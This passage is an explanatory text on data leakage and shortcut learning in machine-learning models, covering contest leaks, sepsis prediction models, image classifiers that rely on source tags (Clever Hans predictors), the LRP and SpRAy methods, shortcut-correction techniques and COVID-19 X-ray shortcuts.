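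The winners came from IBM and Tel Aviv University. While exploring the data, they plotted each candidate by patient number and score from a simple linear model, with cancerous candidates in a different shade (Perlich, Melville and colleagues, 2008, *Breast Cancer Identification*). The patient numbers fell into separate ranges, and the cancer rate differed enormously between them.

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
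|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The team found this by looking at the data, without using importance scores, some of which would have understated it. The cancer rate falls, rises and falls again as the number increases. A linear model gives the raw number a single weight, so it can't represent that pattern and might rank the number low. The winners replaced the number with a label for one of the four ranges. A model built from decision trees could have found the ranges itself.

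The importance of the patient number also depended on the task. In the first task, entrants ranked the candidates and were scored by the area under a curve of the share of cancer patients found against the number of false alarms per image. Only the stretch from 0.2 to 0.3 false alarms counted, so a perfect score was 0.1. Adding the range label raised a linear model's score from 0.0834 to 0.0882, meaning that it found an average of 88% of the cancer patients over that stretch instead of 83%.

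In the second task, entrants listed as many healthy patients as they could, and a single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry. Models without the patient number typically placed a cancer patient among the first 200 or so. With the number, the first cancer patient appeared at around position 1,100. The team listed 1,020 patients and won by a large margin.

Perlich and colleagues guessed that the organisers had combined data from different institutions, perhaps a screening centre where cancer was rare and a treatment hospital where it was common. The organisers later explained that they had drawn on different time periods to get more cancer cases. In either case, the number showed which batch a patient came from. The contest's test set had the same pattern, so using the number raised the test score too.

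Deleting the patient number would not have solved the problem. If the batches came from machines with different settings, for example, the image features might also reveal the batch. To check, Perlich and colleagues tried to predict a patient's range from the 117 features. They used only non-cancerous candidates, because visible signs of cancer would otherwise have helped identify the ranges where cancer was common. Their model identified the lowest range with an AUC of 0.865 and the highest with an AUC of 0.75. They concluded that every entrant had probably benefited from the leak without knowing it, and that all the reported results were likely too high. The experiment does not measure how much the leak raised any particular model's score.

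A patient number can sometimes be a legitimate feature. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) point out in *Medical Data Mining* that if the number ranges corresponded to regions with different cancer rates, a model used in those same regions could fairly rely on them, though recording the region directly would be better. The number is a leak if patients ended up in a batch because they had cancer, which seems to have happened here.

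### A leak in a combination of fields

The same team won a second medical contest that year, run by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. Entrants had to identify hospital records of patients with pneumonia. The organisers therefore deleted the pneumonia codes from the records, which left some patients with no diagnosis codes. A separate field marked whether a record concerned a medical condition or something else, such as a bill. In the test data, any record marked as concerning a medical condition but with no diagnosis codes was a pneumonia case.

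Both fields were needed to identify these cases with certainty, because an unmarked record without codes could be a bill and a marked record with codes could concern any illness. A doctor shown a strong interaction between "no diagnoses" and "concerns a medical condition" would find no medical reason for it.

The relationship between the number of diagnosis codes and pneumonia risk could also have exposed the leak. A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80 when it treated the number of codes as a quantity, which forced risk to rise or fall steadily with the count. The AUC rose to 0.88 when the team let each count have its own weight. Rosset and colleagues argue that an analyst should be suspicious of such a large gain from such a small change, and of the implication that pneumonia risk does not move steadily with the number of diagnoses.

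The team also used software that built features automatically from the linked tables. It reached the same 0.88 without anyone giving it the leak as a feature. The team estimated that the leak alone would score 0.84, and the runner-up scored 0.83. An analyst using such software on a real project could report an excellent result without ever learning what produced it.

Leaks like these are common. Rosset and colleagues list others in the KDD Cups of 2000 and 2007, and say that many of the industrial trial projects they had seen had the same problem. Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed published science and found leaks there too. Their total includes only known errors, and it can't be turned into a rate because nobody has checked every paper in the fields they covered.

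### Sepsis scores that follow the doctor's suspicion

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals use software that warns of sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model is a logistic regression that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics.

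A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already. In that case, the doctor learns nothing new from a sepsis warning based on the order, because the warning comes after the decision it was supposed to inform. Antibiotics would still look reasonable near the top of an importance ranking. Using the order also does not break the simplest rule against leakage, because the order is in the record when the model makes its prediction.

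*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) measured how much this matters. The study examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. It compared three cutoffs, using the highest score the model gave before the cutoff in each stay. The last cutoff was when a clinician first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that the clinician suspected sepsis. The hospital's alert went off at a score of 6.

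| Scores that counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Earlier evaluations had often used the middle cutoff, which excludes everything after the onset of sepsis. But in 85% of sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered one of the four items before the patient met the formal criteria, so a model could warn of sepsis before its official onset and still be later than the doctor. When Kamran and colleagues applied the cutoff to one kind of order at a time, accuracy fell most for blood cultures, to 0.53, and hardly at all for fluids, to 0.61. They suggest that doctors may order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

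The model's reliance on clinicians explains at most part of the fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47, because an earlier cutoff also leaves less information of every kind. The median sepsis patient had 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If having less information lowered both AUCs equally, it accounts for 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, and the other 0.06 comes from something specific to that model.

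Using each patient's highest score may also have helped make the AUC slightly worse than guessing. The median patient with sepsis met the criteria after 5 hours, while the median patient without it stayed for 86 hours and so could have had many more chances to get a high score.

In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". An Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations, which used the model in different workflows, had reported benefits for patients. One before-and-after study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after an alert based on the model was introduced. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider that study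 prone to bias because it used billing codes to identify sepsis, and because greater awareness may have led staff to detect milder cases.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that the warnings came late. Across 145,885 visits in 2023, the alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

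Epic released a second version in 2022, built from decision trees and trained or tuned on each hospital system's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the study counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The new version therefore seems to depend much less than the original on what clinicians have already done. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

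Dutta and colleagues tested the second version on 198,494 visits and stays in another hospital system, where clinicians did not see the scores. The AUC was 0.89 with the definition of sepsis used to train the model. It did not fall when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

They still conclude that accuracy before clinical recognition was not significantly worse. The lactate result is hard to interpret. A second accuracy measure, which tends to be higher when sepsis is more common, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same analysis, so the lactate analysis may have covered sicker patients, among whom sepsis is harder to pick out.

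Moving the cutoff can't remove clinicians' influence on the label. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis went untreated counted as healthy. The model therefore learns partly to predict what doctors will do.

The second version's AUC also depends on which scores are counted. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of 0.86 across 31,951 stays using each patient's highest score, and 0.62 counting every prediction separately.

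### Tracking each feature's share of the error

A fault can also enter the records after a hospital has started using a model. Hospitals usually watch for this by tracking the model's total error over time. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion et al., 2019) proposes splitting the error among the features and tracking each feature's share separately.

The method applies the Shapley value to the error on a case instead of the prediction. For a model f that predicts a number, a case x with true answer y and m features,

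(y − f(x))² = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here φ₀ is the expected error before the model uses any of the case's features, and each other φ is the amount one feature adds to the error, so a negative value means the feature reduced the error. The calculation needs the true answer, so it can only run once the outcome is known.

Suppose that operations last 140 minutes in room 6 and 100 minutes in every other room, and that a model has learned this. If the model treated an operation in room 6 as if it were in another room, its prediction would be off by 40 minutes, a squared error of 1,600. Using the room removes that error, so the room's share is −1,600. Now suppose someone mixes up the labels and a 100-minute operation is marked as room 6. Ignoring the label would give no error and using it gives a squared error of 1,600, so the room's share is +1,600.

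Squaring makes the calculation harder, because the shares of the error do not follow directly from the shares of the prediction. Lundberg and colleagues compare each case with 200 others, one at a time, and average the results. They treat the features as independent, so some comparisons can involve combinations of values that would never occur together.

The researchers tried the method on 147,000 procedures from a hospital's records between 2012 and 2016. A model built from decision trees predicted how long each procedure would take, using 2,185 features known before surgery. They trained it on the first year of data and simulated its use over the next three. Two thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a common kind of software error.

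The plot of total error, averaged over 1,000 neighbouring procedures, showed no visible change when the swap began, but the plot for the room 6 feature changed clearly. The features' shares of the error add up to the total, so the total must have contained the same change, but it was probably too small to see among the normal variation in the other features' shares. For example, if the two rooms handled 2% of procedures and the swap raised the error on those by a fifth, the total would rise by only about 0.4%.

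The plots also revealed two problems that nobody had planned. Soon after the simulated deployment began, the share of error due to the general anaesthesia feature rose sharply and then fell back. The researchers traced this to a temporary configuration fault in the hospital's electronic records that affected some procedures.

The other problem developed slowly. A feature recording atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, reduced the error at first, became less useful over the years and eventually made predictions worse. The records were correct, but new technology and staffing changes had altered how long it took to treat the condition by ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue. The model was still using the old durations.

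The deliberate swap is weak evidence of how often the method would catch a fault, because the researchers knew which of the 2,185 plots to examine. A hospital would have to watch all of them, and a rule that wrongly flagged 1% of stable features would produce about 22 false alarms. The two unplanned findings are better evidence because the researchers did not create those faults.

Predicting surgery duration also suits the method because the true duration is known the same day. For a model that predicts death within a year, the plots would lag by a year.

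These plots detect change, so they would not expose a leak that was present from the start. In the KDD Cup data, the patient number would have reduced the error steadily and looked like one of the best features in the model.

### Checking a suspiciously strong feature

An analyst can look for suspicious features before training a model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) do this in *Bias in the Shadows* with data on encrypted internet traffic. They rank every field by how strongly it is associated with the label, then check whether the field's meaning explains the association. They reason that a model can only use a field as a shortcut if the field is associated with the label. This is true of single fields, but fields with no individual association can still predict the label in combination, as in the earlier example of the two coin flips.

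When a feature looks too strong, the analyst should find out when its value enters the record. The column name doesn't reliably show this, because staff may enter a value hours after the event or correct it once they know the diagnosis. Rosset and colleagues describe a model that predicted which companies would buy IBM products. The team had added text from the companies' websites, but could only get the sites as they were during the study, after the purchases. The word "Websphere", the name of an IBM product, predicted buying that product, most likely because customers mentioned it on their sites after buying it.

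A model should use only values that are available when someone makes the decision it is meant to inform. For the sepsis model, this is before the doctor orders treatment. Values that arrive later must be excluded, even if they are in the record when the software runs.

Next, the analyst should retrain the model without the feature and compare the two versions on the same held-out cases. A large drop in accuracy shows that the feature carried information that the others lack, which could be a leak or a real medical signal. A small drop does not rule out a leak, because other features may carry the same one. Under Perlich and colleagues' test, the leak may still be available to the model if the remaining features can predict the deleted one among patients who all have the same label.

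The last step is to test the model again on records cut off at the time of the decision. Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich recommend in *Leakage in data mining* that developers build this cutoff into their data management from the beginning. It requires a log of when each value arrived, or copies of the records saved at the time. The INFORMS data had no precise timestamps, so nobody could have applied the cutoff to it. Since an early cutoff also removes legitimate information, the analyst should run the same test on a model without the suspect features, as Kamran and colleagues did.

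This procedure starts from one strong feature, so it can miss a leak spread over many weak ones. After the IBM team removed the obvious product names by hand, other words on the websites could still each have leaked a little information about a purchase. None of these words would stand out in a ranking, and retraining without just one of them would change almost nothing. The cutoff would remove this leak if the team had copies of the old websites.

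A cutoff would not have helped in the KDD Cup, because the mammograms themselves contained information about the batch. Detecting that leak requires either testing the model on patients from another source or trying to predict the batch from the image features. The second option depends on having a record of each patient's batch, and the only such record the contest's entrants had was the patient number.

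## Horse photographs recognised by a source tag

The patient number and the antibiotic order were named columns, so an expert could ask whether each belonged in the model. A photograph's features are pixels, and the same pixel may show a horse's ear in one picture and sky in the next, so an expert learns very little from a ranking of pixels over a whole dataset. To find out what an image classifier relies on, researchers usually start with attributions for single pictures and draw them as heatmaps.

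Heatmaps exposed a fault in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare ways of recognising 20 kinds of object. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers. One was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises the small visual patterns in each part of a picture as a long list of numbers and weights each number. On horse pictures, the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. For some of these pictures, the Fisher vector heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a line of text naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag in both the training and test sets.

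The test scores gave only a faint hint of this. On a scale from 0 to 100, the network averaged 72.1 over the 20 categories and the Fisher vector classifier averaged 60.0, but on horses they scored 81.6 and 80.5. Someone might have asked why the weaker method did so well on horses. However, the two methods were also about equal on chairs and sofas, so a narrow gap was not enough to indicate a tag. The tag went unnoticed for almost a decade, probably because people who looked at the pictures paid attention to the horses.

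### Clever Hans

Researchers call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him arithmetic questions in public, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission that included a circus manager and a zoo director found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. People unknowingly tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it. Hans stopped tapping when he saw them relax.

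Pfungst's critics pointed out that he never managed the opposite test, giving Hans false cues to make him answer wrongly. Lapuschkin and colleagues could run both tests because their subject, an image classifier, was easier to work with.

### How the heatmaps work

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values of neurons in the layer below by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. LRP follows the same connections backwards. It starts with the output, such as the score for "horse", and passes it down one layer at a time, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution. Let zᵢⱼ be the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the layer above, Zⱼ the total of all contributions to j, and Rⱼ the share of the output that j has received. Then

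Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Suppose the score for "horse" is 12, and two neurons contributed 8 and 4 to it. The first neuron received 3 from the corner with the tag and 1 from the horse's body, so it passes 6 of its 8 points to the tag and 2 to the horse. The second received equal amounts from both, so it passes 2 points to each. The tag ends up with 8 points and the horse with 4. These add up to 12, and the same holds for a whole picture with pixels p:

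Σ Rₚ = f(x)

Unlike the Shapley value, LRP needs no stand-in for absent features, because it never removes any. It requires access to the model's internal weights, and the user has to choose among several versions of the rule. When two contributions nearly cancel, the formula above can produce very large multipliers. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 total only 0.1, so the neuron's points are multiplied by 30 and −29. One version avoids this by adding a small number to the total, and another favours positive contributions. For the Fisher vector classifier, the last step spreads each visual pattern's points evenly over the pixels it covers, which makes the heatmaps coarser than the network's.

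### Cutting the tag out and pasting it in

To check the heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of horse pictures. The Fisher vector classifier's horse score dropped sharply, and the classifier no longer recognised an example picture as a horse. The network's score hardly changed. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

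These tests are stronger evidence than the heatmap because they measure what the model does. A heatmap depends on the rule chosen to compute it, and although its scores add up to the output, removing a high-scoring region may not lower the output by that region's score. People can also deliberately alter a model so that its heatmaps show almost anything while its predictions stay the same, according to work cited in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020).

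Cutting out the tag might have lowered the score by damaging the picture, but this is unlikely because the network's score stayed steady on the same edited pictures. Damage would not explain why a picture of a car was classified as a horse once the tag was added. The edited car pictures are also realistic, since a photo agency could easily put its tag on a picture of a car.

The car in the published example stands on a green meadow, which is a likely place for a horse. The classifier did not classify the picture as a horse without the tag, so adding the tag changed the result. But the example does not show whether the tag would have worked as well on a city street. Testing whether the tag and the meadow interact would take four pictures of the car, one with both, one with only the tag, one with only the meadow, and one with neither. The heatmap can't show whether they interact, just as the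 attributions for Models A and B could not.

The tag also can't account for the whole score of 80.5, since four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag.

### Sorting the heatmaps into groups

Reading thousands of heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a reader may miss a pattern that appears in only a few. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps for one class into groups.

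The method first computes a heatmap for every picture in the class and shrinks each one to the same small grid. The team used 20 by 20 cells, and other sizes from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results. The algorithm then links each heatmap to the few that resemble it most. If the classifier recognises some horses by the tag and others by the rider, the links should form two groups with few connections between them.

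To find such groups, the algorithm writes the links as a table W, with a 1 wherever two heatmaps are linked and a 0 elsewhere. It then computes L = D − W, where D lists the number of links each heatmap has. The eigenvalues of L are numbers that summarise its structure, and the number of zeros among them equals the number of completely separate groups. For example, if there are four heatmaps, with the first linked to the second and the third to the fourth, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the second heatmap to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and about 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. The team used a rescaled version of L, which allows comparisons between classes with different numbers of pictures.

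In the last step, a person looks at the pictures in each group and decides what they have in common. The eigenvalues for "horse" in the Fisher vector classifier had clear gaps, and the team identified four strategies:

- a horse, usually with a rider
- a source tag in an upright picture
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag in a wide picture

The second and fourth strategies are the same shortcut. SpRAy probably separated them because the tag lands in different parts of the grid when pictures of different shapes are squeezed to the same size. One shortcut can therefore produce several groups, so the number of groups is not the number of faults. The third strategy explains how the classifier recognised some of the horses without a tag, and it would fail on a horse in a stable.

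The same analysis found no separate groups in the network's heatmaps for horses or in the horse photographs themselves. The groups in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps reflected how it used the photographs, so sorting the photographs by appearance would not have revealed them.

### Aeroplanes and the edge of the picture

Until then, the network had seemed to be the reliable model of the two. The team had inspected its heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand and found nothing wrong. SpRAy then showed large eigengaps for "aeroplane", and one small group of heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the images.

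The network accepts only square pictures, so the team's software had made wide photographs square by copying the pixels along their edges outwards. For a plane in flight, this added smooth blue bands above and below, which the network had learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. Because the researchers had introduced this shortcut while preparing the data, nobody could have found it by looking through the original photographs.

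They confirmed this by filling the added area in other ways. The aeroplane score fell when they used mirrored parts of the picture or a random colour. It fell most with random noise and least with sky blue. In pictures without aeroplanes, adding a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, and bands above and below the picture had more effect than bands at the sides. These results match the heatmaps, although the network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves.

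### ImageNet and models trained without labels

With 20 classes, a person can compare each class's eigenvalues. ImageNet has many more classes and over a million pictures, so Anders and colleagues added a score that ranks the classes. For each class, they group the heatmaps in several ways, measure how far apart the groups are relative to the spread within them, and average the results. An analyst starts with the highest-scoring classes. A high score means only that the model treats some pictures in the class very differently from others, so an expert still has to judge whether the difference is a fault. One shortcut their work highlighted was a logo on pictures of garbage trucks.

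Many developers now start from a foundation model, which has learned to represent images without task-specific labels, and train a small classifier on top of it. A shortcut in the foundation model can affect every classifier built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts by examining why a model represents two pictures as similar. Similarity depends on pairs of features, because a logo in one picture makes it more similar to another only if the other contains something that matches. So they used a version of LRP that divides the similarity score among pairs of regions, one from each picture.

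CLIP, a model that learns by matching images with captions, rated two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the lower left corner. When researchers added the logo to every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck, a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5% accuracy, while an ordinary classifier trained only with labels fell from 83.8% to 83.2%. Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text raised accuracy with the logo to 85.0%.

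In pictures of fish, all three foundation models tested responded to the people and very little to the fish. Two of the models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, were trained to match different crops of the same photograph. A person in the middle of the picture is enough to match the crops, so this training did little to make the models represent the fish. When the test used only pictures containing people, with the kinds of fish rebalanced, Barlow Twins dropped from 83.1% to 75.6%.

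Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts come more from the training method than from the data. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had reached a similar conclusion about models that learn what normal examples look like and flag anything unusual. Kauffmann and colleagues tested one such model on pictures of factory products and found that it relied partly on fine pixel noise. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out this noise, the share of defective products the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. As with the aeroplanes, the weakness involved an image preparation step that most people would not think to check.

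### Correcting the model

The obvious repair for the horse classifier is to delete the tagged pictures and train again, but this throws away a fifth of the horses. Anders and colleagues propose two alternatives. One adds the tag to pictures of other classes and continues training, so that the tag no longer indicates a horse. The other, called P-ClArC, changes the network's internal representation of a picture, which is a list of numbers x. A simple classifier learns to separate pictures with the tag from pictures without it, which gives a direction v (of length 1) that represents the tag. With z as the average representation of the pictures without the tag, the correction is

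h(x) = x − v(v·x) + v(v·z)

This replaces the part of x that lies along v with the average value for clean pictures. For example, if x has two coordinates, v points along the second, and clean pictures average 1 on it, then a picture at (3, 5) moves to (3, 1). The method assumes that nothing useful lies along v. If some of the information that identifies a horse lies along v, the correction removes that too.

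*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) compares P-ClArC with four other methods. RR-ClArC trains the network further with a penalty for responding to v. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set of pictures balanced between those that fit the shortcut and those that contradict it. Group DRO gives more weight in training to whichever group of pictures has the largest errors. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates altered pictures that change the model's prediction and asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label.

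The researchers deliberately made the problem hard. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 pictures for training and validation, and the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of cases. They used the follicle pictures, a medical dataset, without changing them. The table shows accuracy averaged equally over the four combinations of class and shortcut, so a model that relies entirely on the shortcut would score about 50%.

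| Task | Shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling or not | Boldness of a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond or not | Gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour tint | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
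| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The uncorrected models had looked excellent on validation data with the same shortcut, scoring 97.5% on the squares and 99.0% on the tissue.

CFKD performed best on six of the nine dataset versions that Delzer and Bender tested. Bender helped develop CFKD, and its teacher in this study was a model trained on unbiased data, which stood in for a human expert who makes few mistakes. DFR was at a disadvantage because it works best with pictures the model has not seen, and the study had none to spare. No method was reliable on every dataset. On a second version of the tissue data, where the link between tint and cancer was weaker, CFKD brought no improvement and DFR performed best.

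Every method except CFKD also requires labels showing which pictures contain the shortcut, and the results in the table are based on perfect labels. Since these aren't available in practice, the researchers repeated the experiment using SpRAy to label the pictures. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine versions. The labels were almost perfect for the plain squares. For the faces, SpRAy put 30 pictures in the group of unsmiling people with a bold watermark, but only 20% of them belonged there. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on the follicles, which is lower than the uncorrected model's score.

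Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers tried many settings and then drew the groups by hand on plots of the heatmaps. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who did not know it could have obtained the same results. SpRAy looks much less useful here than in the horse case. But the horse tag was either present or absent and appeared in a fifth of the pictures, while the rare groups here made up 2% of a class.

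In some of the failures, SpRAy may have found further shortcuts that the researchers had not planted. In the tissue data, it picked out a few pictures with a black bar across them, all of healthy tissue. In the hair data, it grouped people by background colour. The researchers did not test whether either pattern was a shortcut.

### When every picture has the shortcut

SpRAy finds a shortcut by contrasting pictures where the model uses it with pictures where it does not. If every horse picture had a tag in the same corner and the classifier always relied on it, all the heatmaps would look alike and form a single group with no eigengap, as they would for a sound model. The study of faces came close to this, because every picture had a watermark and only its boldness varied. Delzer and Bender had expected better results there, since the original case also involved text in a corner. They suggest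 that the watermark's constant presence was part of the difficulty, along with the small groups.

A shortcut that a classifier uses for almost every image in a class is easy to see in a single heatmap or in the average heatmap for that class. The Fisher vector classifier recognised almost every boat mainly by the water in the lower part of the image. When SpRAy sorted the boat heatmaps into groups, it found only one or two weakly separated groups, but the average heatmap was brightest along the bottom. An analyst should therefore look at the average heatmap for each class before sorting the heatmaps into groups.

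Averaging heatmaps fails when the shortcut, such as a tag, changes position between pictures, because it blurs into the background. It also fails when the shortcut covers the object, because a heatmap only shows where the model found its evidence. A bright patch on cancerous tissue could mean that the model relies on the shape of the cells or on the tint of the hospital's pictures. SpRAy can use scores from the network's inner layers, where such properties may be easier to separate, but on the second version of the tissue data it still assigned about a third of the healthy pictures to the wrong hospital.

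The model's reliance on the tag would also be harder to remove if every horse picture had the tag and no other picture did. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC learn the direction v by comparing pictures of the same class with and without the tag, and no class would have both kinds. DFR and Group DRO need examples of every combination of class and tag. Of the five methods, only CFKD could still work, because it can generate the missing pictures. Without CFKD, someone would have to find horse photographs from another source.

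## COVID-19 X-rays classified by markings in place of disease

In 2020 many researchers trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, partly to help hospitals that were short of laboratory tests. They had few X-rays of infected patients, so they often took those from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Almost any difference between the collections could then predict the label, just as the source tag would predict "horse" if it appeared on every horse photograph and no others.

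In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated what neural networks learn when trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They had to train the networks themselves because other researchers had published instructions for building their models but not the models themselves, DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021.

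### When the collection gives away the label

The researchers assembled two datasets. In the first, which followed common practice, the negatives were 112,120 X-rays from the hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the positives came from GitHub-COVID, a public collection of 408 X-rays taken from figures in scientific papers and other web sources. Of these, 312 showed patients with COVID-19. The second dataset came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, with 96,270 negatives from one hospital and 1,596 positives from several.

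A program that could only tell the collections apart, and knew nothing about lungs, would get an AUC of 0.9996 on the GitHub–NIH dataset and a perfect 1 on the Valencia dataset. The networks came close to this on held-out X-rays and did much worse on an external test, which used the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues report these AUCs:

| Training data | Held-out test | External test |
|---|---|---|
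| GitHub–NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing gives 0.5, so the first network lost about half its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%. The researchers had expected the Valencia data to be safer because all of it came from one region.

A drop like this can have other causes. The researchers tried simpler models, which might have learned fewer shortcuts, but the gap remained. The two datasets also defined COVID-19 differently. Published X-rays tend to show visible disease, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients there may have had normal-looking lungs. When the researchers counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, the external AUC of the Valencia network rose only from 0.70 to 0.74.

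### What the heatmaps highlighted

To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues drew heatmaps with a method called Expected Gradients. It compares an X-ray x with reference X-rays x′, here uninfected patients from the training data. For each pixel i, it computes

φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (slope of the output with respect to pixel i)

and measures the slope at random points on the way from x′ to x. If a pixel has brightness 0.9 in the X-ray and 0.2 in the reference, and the slope averages 10, the pixel gets 7 points.

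Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the laterality marker, a letter that labels the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between collections. Others highlighted arrows and notes that only GitHub-COVID contained, the image edges and corners, the outline of the heart, or the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these to look for COVID-19. The appearance of the heart and diaphragm depends on how the patient stood and on the direction of the X-ray beam.

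The researchers then swapped the markers on an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. For the uninfected patient, the network's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50%. For the infected patient, the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of nearly 99%. The marker had a large effect on both X-rays, but other features of the infected patient's X-ray still led the network to classify it as positive.

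As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and computed p = (r + 1)/(1,000 + 1), where r is the number of random swaps with a larger effect than the marker. No random patch had a larger effect on the infected patient's X-ray, and four did on the other X-ray, giving p-values of 0.001 and 0.005. In a similar test, moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive X-rays, raised the log odds from −11.24 to −4.77. These p-values show that the marker and shoulders matter more than most patches in those X-rays, but not how often the network relies on them across the dataset.

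### Generated X-rays

To learn which features of the highlighted areas mattered, DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make X-rays of uninfected patients look like those in the COVID-19-positive collection, and vice versa.

They used CycleGAN, in which one generator, G, converts negative X-rays into positives and another, F, converts positives into negatives. Two other networks learn to distinguish generated X-rays from real ones, and the generators learn to produce X-rays that these networks classify as real. With this training alone, G could produce any convincing positive X-ray, regardless of its input. Training therefore also penalises the difference between an X-ray x and F(G(x)), the same X-ray after conversion in both directions, so G learns to keep most of the patient's image and change what distinguishes the positive and negative collections.

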